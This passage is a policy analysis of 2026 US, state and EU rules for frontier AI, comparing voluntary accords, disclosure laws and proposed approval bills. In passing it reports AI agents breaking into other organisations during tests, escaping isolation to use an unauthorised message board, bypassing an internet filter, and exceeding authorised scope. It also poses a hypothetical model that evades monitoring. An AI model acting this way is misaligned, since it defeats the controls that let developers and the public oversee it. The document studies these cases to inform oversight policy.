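Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its head, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and a lawyer with no background in the technology industry. AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that Ferguson, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael and the federal personnel director Scott Kupor lead it with him. The Force is a committee of senior officials, and Trump's announcement did not give it the power to license or fine anyone.

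Clayton said the Force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the proper federal role. That period ends in early February 2027, counting from Trump's announcement. The Force will also review how the government learns of breaches and recommend ways to strengthen its response under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. Its members are also considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable.

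The accord itself had no timetable. On 3 December members of the Force met the signatories and, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced these dates:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for monitoring models |
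| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place; "aim to" have a board committee review compliance |

Outsiders can now check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, which they could not do with the September text. It will be harder to tell whether the audit is good. The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so an auditor may start work without settled standards to audit against. A company that misses a deadline still faces no penalty under the accord.

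### Does the government already approve releases?

Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. They say it would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, the United States has already moved well beyond self-policing.

Press reports from July 2026 give the claim some support. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating which companies and other bodies could use the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. But in the same report, reposted in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the government approves releases.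 Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, nonetheless saw power shifting from the companies to the government, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

The official documents describe something weaker. In the June order, choosing partners together is one step in a voluntary framework. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and the accord doesn't add such a requirement. The unpublished framework may contain further commitments, but the order gives officials no authority to make them compulsory. A developer that released a model without consulting anyone would not violate the order or the accord.

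The government might still penalize a company that does not cooperate. Section 3(c) limits only what officials can claim under that section, and a later clause preserves every power agencies already hold under other laws. Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that the administration used one of those powers, export controls, against a leading AI company earlier in 2026 with little or no justification. Michael has said the administration would probably do so again to a company that does not "cooperate". Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, had raised a similar possibility in June, asking whether the government would use the early review to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions.

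"Approval before release" overstates the law, but it may describe fairly well how a cautious company behaves, because the company knows the government could do more than ask. The public evidence is mostly anonymous accounts, so it is unclear how often this pressure has changed a release.

An informal system should trouble people who favour self-policing because they distrust government. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that a president could punish a company for a model he considers "too woke", and no statute limits the government to acting on the riskiest uses of AI. The government has not named an agency to judge compliance or defined what counts as a breach. A licensing law could at least set criteria and a right of appeal. Companies have neither under an informal system, and the public has no assurance that the government will step in when a model is dangerous.

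### What companies have done when restraint was costly

Self-policing depends on companies holding back even when it is against their interests. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

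A serious argument for Anthropic's revision of its pledge is that if a careful developer stops while its rivals continue, less careful people may build the same technology. But the revision removes the promise in a close race, when the temptation to skip precautions is greatest. It also shows how little a voluntary pledge binds a company, since Anthropic could rewrite its own. The accord's signatories could do much the same with theirs.

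Better evidence that the companies can restrain themselves came in the summer of 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

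No law required either company to pause in August. But both did so after their models had broken into other organisations, and each paused only part of its work. OpenAI began rolling out its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large run. The pauses suggest that a company will accept a short delay to repair a fault that has already embarrassed it. They are weaker evidence that it would stop because of a danger that had not yet materialised.

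OpenAI went further in September after an agent in a training run got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

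Holding back a model weeks before its release is expensive and gives competitors time to catch up, so the decision is good evidence that internal tests can lead a company to change its launch plan. But the company also had a commercial reason to hold this model back, because few businesses would want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

A harder test of self-restraint is a model that serves its customers well but endangers everyone else. Mythos is the closest example. Anthropic kept it from the public in April because of what it could do to the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals. It limited access to roughly 50 organisations at first and about 200 from June. The company gave up sales to the general public to protect outsiders, although it could still serve large customers. GPT-5.6 is weaker evidence of self-restraint because the government had asked OpenAI to limit that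 release.

Some signatories doubt that each company can manage oversight alone. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to pace the development of new models, and Altman and Musk backed him. A company that slows down needs to know that its rivals have too. Under the accord, the six companies meet regularly but have no right to see one another's audits.

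## The case for disclosure and audits, and the laws that already require them

The White House accord gives neither officials nor the public a right to read what a company's auditors find. Supporters of mandatory disclosure would change that first. They want the government to see what companies are building and to employ people who can understand it. They would postpone detailed safety rules until someone knows enough to write them well.

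### Keeping options open

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) bases the case for disclosure and audits on four assumptions. The first is that AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years. The second is that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to limit the harm. The third is that a technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight. The fourth is that a competent regulator takes years to build, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will start too late.

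Proponents of disclosure and audits cite the history of technology against two simpler alternatives, leaving everything to the market and regulating early. The market approach fails in extreme cases, because hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. But early rules often miss their target. For example, Congress passed a law on home taping in 1992, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately.

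Some advocates of disclosure and audits propose that the government collect information and build up its staff. Companies would publish what they safely can and report more sensitive material confidentially to a federal agency. Outside auditors would check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. The government would also protect whistleblowers, test models itself, help companies guard their model weights against theft, and pay enough to hire experts.

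The burden on companies would be small. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden and later abandoned would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The companies did not oppose the basic idea when the government asked for comments.

The word "radical" refers to how much the government should spend. Winter and Bullock argue that even a 5% chance of improving such a large transition would justify the money many times over. This is a good answer to objections about cost, but it is less useful for choosing between measures, because almost any harmless programme could be justified the same way.

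### California, New York and Illinois

California acted first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, and places most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model.

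The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

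Each company writes its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a large developer breaks it, so a vague framework is legally safer than a strict one. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but it did not require Anthropic to keep the pledge.

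The revenue test leaves another gap. Safe Superintelligence, which plans no product before superintelligence, could train an extremely capable model without earning $500 million in a year. It would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about any model it released, but it would not need a framework or face the law's civil penalties, which apply only to large developers.

SB 53 was stricter as a bill. One version required audits from 2030, a date the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said would give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require audits. Amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later analysis by the committee. California added two more laws on outside checks in 2026. SB 813 concerns independent organisations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405 concerns the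 registration of AI auditors.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed a rewritten version in March 2026. That version requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York allows 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

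Under the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement lists only the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the bill sets no safety test for accepting it, so the requirement resembles a licence only in form. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day. A more important provision lets a new office in the state's financial regulator add reporting requirements without new legislation, which is the kind of flexibility Winter and Bullock recommend.

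Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which was signed in July 2026 and also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit requirement as the most significant difference from the other two states' laws.

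In Illinois, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also bars the developer from tying the auditor's fee to the result. It gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

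These terms are much firmer than the accord's. But the Illinois auditor mainly checks compliance, which is only half of what Winter and Bullock want an audit to do. A company with a weak framework could pass by following it.

### The European Union and Britain

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These providers must test their models (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, while providers of models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply.

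An EU code of practice sets out how companies can comply. It calls for a safety framework and a separate report on each model. Winter and Bullock find that the American state laws require much less information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California makes companies inform the public, while the EU makes them inform regulators.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or order the company to withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up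 to €300 million, whereas the maximum for a first violation in any of the three states is $1 million.

Britain has no law specific to frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release, but developers give it access voluntarily. Winter and Bullock call the institute world-leading and put its funding at about ten times that of its American counterpart. Britain therefore has much of the expertise they recommend but no legal right to the information. The American states can require developers to disclose information but lack that expertise.

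| Law | In force | Incident reports | Outside audit | Maximum penalty | Internal deployment | Power to stop a training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | None | $1 million per violation | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | None |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million | As in California | None |
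| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | 72 hours | Every year | $1 million, then $3 million | As in California, plus the audit | None |
| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025; Commission's powers from August 2026 | Without undue delay | None in general, but the Commission can evaluate models | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Mainly models bound for the EU market | No express power; can restrict sale or require risk reduction |

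### Models that stay inside the company

All three state laws cover internal deployment. A company's framework must describe how it manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments it makes of those risks. The public doesn't see these summaries, which are exempt from public records laws. A company has to publish a risk report only when it makes a model available to others, so no report is required for a model that stays in-house.

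The EU's AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market. Its preamble exempts a model used purely for internal processes, as long as the model is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A provider that plans to release a model has to evaluate it beforehand, so the Act also covers part of the development work. It would have been hard to apply the Act to the in-house research model behind the Hugging Face attack.

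The state laws might not have required a report of that attack either. A "critical safety incident" generally has to involve death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, and the break-in caused none of these. An incident can also qualify without such harm if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation and used an unauthorised message board. It is debatable whether that was deception and whether it raised the catastrophic risk enough to qualify.

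The breach of Australia's Medicare portal fits the law's definition of an incident even less well. OpenAI was slow to notify Australia, but a 72-hour deadline applies only if the law counts the event as an incident. California's lawmakers deliberately narrowed the definition. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, one of the bill's changes limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm. This spares companies from reporting every near miss, but those reports are how a regulator would learn about a danger before anyone was hurt.

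### Enforcement so far

There is little enforcement to judge. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect, and the Commission had held its powers for only four months by early December 2026. California's law is nearly a year old, but the state's first report on incidents is not due until 1 January 2027. The report will be anonymised and aggregated, so it may show how many incidents companies reported but not which companies reported them.

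Enforcement also depends on very few people. In all three states, only the attorney general can seek the penalties of $1 million or more, though New York's new office can impose the daily fine for a missing disclosure statement. California also lets the employees it protects as whistleblowers sue over retaliation, according to Wilson Sonsini. That protection covers only staff whose job is to handle the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside the safety team who reported a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking, and releasing a dangerous model might not break any law.

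### Knowing is not the same as stopping

Suppose a company reports to California in its quarterly summary that a model it uses internally has begun to evade monitoring. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to the summary to staff with a specific need to know, and SB 53 gives nobody the power to order the company to stop. The attorney general could seek a penalty if the company had broken its own framework or lied about the risk, but a company that described the danger honestly and carried on within that framework would have complied with the law.

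Supporters of disclosure reply that it produces the evidence and expertise that stronger powers require. An official who has read several years of incident reports can better judge when a shutdown is justified, and a legislature with a record of incidents can write a narrower law. The state laws give this argument some support. Within ten months, California required disclosure, New York adopted similar rules with a shorter deadline, and Illinois added audits. At the federal level, the proposed FRONTIER Act combines reporting and audits with an emergency power to suspend development, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

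But the expertise has to build up in an agency that can use it. The confidential summaries go to emergency-management offices in California and Illinois and to a financial regulator in New York. Winter and Bullock themselves think that state governments generally lack the capacity to use such detailed reports or keep them secure, and that a federal agency should collect them. No federal agency does so yet, so the federal government may never analyse the evidence the states are gathering.

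Winter and Bullock would regulate once the need becomes clear, but they also warn that institutions tend to misjudge exponential change until it is too late, as some epidemiologists did with COVID-19 in early 2020. If AI improves that fast, the need may become clear only after the time when regulation would have been useful. One of their suggestions, conditional rules that take effect when a specified trigger occurs, would partly solve this. But a legislature would still have to agree on the trigger in advance, so it would be writing at least one important rule under the uncertainty they want to avoid.

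They deliberately leave broad emergency powers off their list because, in their view, the government appeared to be abusing national security powers in 2026 to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute, and could use the same powers against other companies. Anyone who wants a power to stop training has to explain who would hold it and what would prevent its misuse. But leaving emergency powers out does not remove the danger from AI, and a government that has only information will have to improvise in an emergency.

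### Who should make the rules

Politicians in Washington have disagreed since 2025 about pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. That June the House's budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation, and Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act days later, as Jones Walker notes. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the New York law as in tension with the administration's preference for a single federal framework.

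The case for pre-emption is reasonable, and Winter and Bullock accept much of it. Companies offer the same models across the country, and only the federal government is likely to develop the expertise to regulate them well. One state's rules can also have effects in the other 49, whose voters had no say in them. A company has one safety framework for its models, so an auditor hired to satisfy Illinois will in practice examine how the company behaves everywhere.

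Winter and Bullock object to pre-empting state laws before Congress has decided what should replace them. Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023, so a broad moratorium would be hard to reverse and might never be followed by federal rules. They point out that Congress has previously displaced state rules on new technologies only after settling its own approach, even when that approach was to deregulate. California's SB 53 similarly overrides city and county rules on catastrophic AI risk but replaces them with a statewide law.

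The three state laws do not yet create much of the patchwork that companies fear. They use the same thresholds and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk, and they differ mainly in deadlines, filings and the Illinois audit. All three also provide for companies to meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, once one exists. Both points weaken the argument for urgent federal pre-emption, although more states could pass less compatible laws.

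After the November 2026 elections, the argument shifted towards how much state law a federal law should override. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking the FRONTIER Act to set a national minimum, overriding only state laws less strict than its own rules, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both chambers, but any bill still needs Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect before the new Congress convenes.

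## The case for government testing and approval before release

A regulator that only receives reports has to improvise when one is alarming. Supporters of government testing want officials to examine a model before its public release, and the stronger proposals would also let them block the release. OpenAI was an early advocate of that power, but its 2026 plan for a federal law would not grant it.

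### Licences, medicines and reactors

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to take licences away from companies that broke its safety standards. He also called for independent audits and for tests of dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape. According to CSIS, the political climate has changed dramatically since OpenAI openly supported licensing.

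Six days later, in *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international version. They expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. The new agency would cover only projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they deployed a model. They also suggested that leading developers could agree to limit how much AI capabilities grow each year.

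The usual domestic comparisons are with medicines and nuclear power, which would lead to different laws. A drug company runs its own trials, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may sell the drug. A nuclear regulator steps in much earlier, licensing a plant before it may operate and inspecting it afterwards. An unapproved drug in a laboratory endangers few people, but a reactor can do its worst damage before it has sold any electricity. Frontier models are closer to reactors in this respect, since the break-ins of summer 2026 all happened during tests.

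Senators proposed a single reviewing office before the recent incidents. S. 5616, introduced in the U.S. Congress that ended in January 2025, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, certain chips and rented computing power.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, led the 2023 hearing at which Altman testified. Two years later they proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which would require the Department of Energy to set up a compulsory testing programme within 90 days of enactment. The department runs the national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons, so it already has staff who handle secret and dangerous technology.

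Developers above a compute threshold would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data and weights, along with details of its design and training. The department would then run classified tests in which expert teams try to defeat the model's safeguards as a skilled attacker would. Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks found. Anyone who released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. That minimum would be small for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, or about $55 million a day, but the bill sets no maximum.

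Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes S. 2938 as forcing developers to submit models for testing before they reach the market. The bill does require testing, but it does not require approval. Its ban on release applies only to a company that fails to participate or withholds information, so a company that cooperated fully could still release its model after a terrible report.

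The bill leaves approval for Congress to decide later, based on the test results. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing. The plan would also propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing, and the secretary would update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

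S. 2938 would also require the programme to assess whether AI systems could reach superintelligence or escape human control. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the programme would have to develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis from a research institute that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, praises the bill for taking the prospect seriously. But the department could not carry out any of these options without further legislation, and a plan due after almost a year might arrive late if AI research speeds up as fast as the companies predict.

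### Three newer proposals

By December 2026 three other proposals were at the centre of the debate.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It relies on private inspectors, called independent verification organisations, which the government would license. A new under secretary of commerce would oversee them, receive incident reports and write the detailed rules (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The government could also suspend a model's development or deployment (Foundation for American Innovation, *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*). Trahan has since been revising the bill. Her version would add disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, Lau and colleagues report, but by late November she had published only a summary of it.

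House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The act would require companies to write safety frameworks, report incidents and let outsiders check their work. The government could fine them and, in an emergency, stop a model that posed "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). States could adopt stricter rules. Beyer said the three were still seeking advice on the text.

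Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December as part of a larger package (announcement carried by Targeted News Service). Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as requiring approval before release. Schiff argued in October that federal oversight is needed because companies that take safety seriously risk falling behind competitors that do not, which makes voluntary restraint hard to sustain (speech reported in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*).

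### One model under three laws

Suppose each proposal became law on 1 July 2027. A developer finishes a model, M, that November, uses it for its own research, and plans to release it on 1 March 2028. M is excellent at breaking into computers, and its safeguards stop most but not all attempts to misuse that skill.

A licensed private verifier would examine M under the FRONTIER Act. According to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this kind of oversight, the standard for both the developer and the verifier would be adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. But the rule for licensing verifiers would not be due until 28 December 2027, 180 days after enactment. That would leave the government about nine weeks to license the first verifiers in time for one to examine M before its release.

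Suppose the verifier considers M's safeguards inadequate. The suspension power covers development as well as deployment, so it could in principle stop M while it was still in-house. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early, rather than act "only once a catastrophe is imminent". M's imperfect safeguards may not make a catastrophe imminent. An earlier draft would have let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block a product that a verifier had found too dangerous, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. A court process like that would suit M much better than an emergency order.

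The MONITOR Act would reverse the default by keeping M off the market until the government approved it. Officials could refuse permission, or ask for better safeguards first, without having to prove an emergency. The developer would have to make the case for release and would bear the cost of any delay. How well this worked would depend mainly on the standard for approval and the deadline for a decision. A rule that applied only at release would also not cover M's four months of in-house work.

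The SAFE AI Act would probably come too late for M. With the 18-month delay that Hashim and colleagues report, most of the Act's measures would take effect in January 2029. M would be released to the public ten months earlier, under whatever state laws then applied. A successor released in 2029 would need a safety framework and an outside check, and the government could stop it if the danger was serious and immediate. Like the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act would allow a model's release unless somebody found strong enough grounds to stop it.

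The three laws might lead to the same result for an ordinary model. They differ most for a model like M, which is worrying but not clearly catastrophic. Only the MONITOR Act would let officials hold M back because of a reasonable doubt. That power is the best argument for approval, and also the main reason people who distrust the government oppose it.

### The delay and the growth clause in SAFE

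An 18-month delay would give officials time to write rules and hire people, and companies time to adapt. But a law signed in July 2027 would then take effect in January 2029, about ten months after March 2028, when OpenAI's leaders think AI may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research. President Trump would also have only a few weeks left in office, so the next president's officials would do most of the enforcing. Congress could set a shorter delay for incident reports and emergency orders, which need far less preparation than a system of outside audits.

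The SAFE draft reportedly also has a clause allowing limits on the growth of capabilities, though the sponsors did not mention it in their announcement. Such a clause would go beyond anything in S. 2938, whose tests cover one model at a time. Under a limit on growth, officials would compare a new model with earlier ones and could object if it was too big an advance over its predecessor, even if it had passed every safety test.

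To apply the clause, officials would need a measure of capability, a starting point and a permitted rate of increase. Suppose they used METR's time horizon, which has been doubling about every four months, and allowed it to double only every eight. Over a year, the horizon would grow to about 2.8 times its starting length instead of eight times. But METR's horizon is an uneven scale, which makes it a poor basis for a legal limit. A developer could also hold down its score on the chosen test while improving the model in other ways. Whether slowing AI down is a good idea is a separate question, which depends on what developers would do with the extra time.

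### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed his order on voluntary testing. In it, OpenAI accepts much of what the bills contain, including yearly outside audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection and enforceable consequences for companies that fail to comply. The plan would also make government testing compulsory for the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would do the testing.

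But CAISI could only evaluate a model and recommend safeguards. According to the blueprint, CAISI's role is "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings, explain what it had done about them and then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks, while SAFE and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let states set stricter rules.

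This falls far short of a licence that an agency could take away. OpenAI also writes in the blueprint that no single company should decide the pace of AI innovation, yet it leaves each company to decide on its own releases. OpenAI could reply that Congress would set the rules and that published findings would put real pressure on a company. A company that ignored a public warning and then caused a disaster would struggle to defend itself in court. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a detailed critique, notes that the blueprint states liability only as a general principle, although the other duties depend on liability for their force.

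The blueprint is stronger on models that stay in-house. Private assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine developers' internal deployments and their progress towards recursive self-improvement, both of which a test at release would miss. But the duty to report incidents covers "deployed models", which might exclude a research model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI published the blueprint about six weeks before that attack.

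Anthropic's Dario Amodei now goes further than OpenAI. On 30 November he proposed independent safety testing, with government authority to block unsafe models, and risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### Other ways to stop a model

The coverage of two narrower bills depends heavily on their wording. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, and defying an emergency order would cost a company up to $20 million a day. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would not have covered that attack, as Broadband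 Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) shows, because it applies to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents that occur during structured testing.

The bill may also fail to cover new models. It would apply to a system only if the computing for its training had cost more than $100 million and it had earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. M would have earned nothing before its release, so regulators could not order its shutdown until it had been on sale long enough to earn $500 million, unless they counted it as a new version of an older product.

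The American AI Security Act comes closer to an approval regime. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before its release and again after any substantial change. The NSA would have 30 days to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations to release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This would work well for M, whose main danger is hacking, but less well for a model that was hard to control and had no special skill with weapons.

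Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, has proposed a National AI Charter Act that would require any AI company valued at $1 billion or more to obtain a charter from Congress and renew it every ten years. High-risk systems would need separate federal approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the proposal does not define "AI company", so it is unclear which companies would need a charter.

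| Proposal | Check before release | Power to stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Compulsory tests by the Energy Department | Only if the developer does not cooperate | Introduced September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Review by a licensed private verifier | Suspension in an emergency | In committee; revision under way |
| MONITOR Act | Approval required | Refusal of approval | Introduced 3 December |
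| SAFE AI Act | Outside check of the developer's safety work | Emergency order against a serious and immediate danger | Outline |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None | Shutdown order after an incident | In committee |
| American AI Security Act | NSA review of up to 60 days | Release generally depends on following NSA recommendations | In committee |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Compulsory CAISI evaluation | None | Company proposal |

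### Objections

Critics of licensing have long warned that large companies will use it to keep out competitors, as the FTC's Andrew Ferguson did when he spoke of a "moat". An established developer can spread the cost of lawyers and testing over billions in sales, while a start-up can't. Sponsors reply by limiting their bills to the most expensive models. A company that can spend $100 million on computing for one model can probably also handle a 60-day review. OpenAI doesn't want an approval requirement, which is also some evidence against the critics' warning, since a market leader that saw approval as a useful barrier should want it. But Anthropic's chief executive does want the government to be able to block models, so the companies' preferences don't settle whether licensing would keep out competitors.

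Capture is more likely to happen through the inspectors. Private verifiers that compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Fathom replies that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work failed in practice, but that threat would be most effective after something had gone wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier labs to test.

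Delaying a model's release has a real downside, because a model that helps criminals break into computers also helps defenders find the flaws first. A fixed deadline for the government limits the delay. The American AI Security Act sets it at 60 days, not much longer than the six weeks by which Anthropic says it voluntarily delayed its next model. If the government misses the deadline, both OpenAI's blueprint and the Act would let the developer release the model, which stops an agency from blocking it by doing nothing. But this also gives companies a reason to want the agency small and overworked. Congress could instead let officials ask a court for more time if they could point to a specific danger.

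Doubts about the tests themselves are harder to answer. The Washington Examiner article, which supports licensed verifiers, argues that the government cannot simply run the tests because "the tests don't exist yet". Experts can learn a great deal by attacking a model, but they can't say when they have tested enough to call it safe. Drug regulators have less of this problem because a trial measures a known outcome in a fixed number of patients, while a model may end up in situations that no tester thought of.

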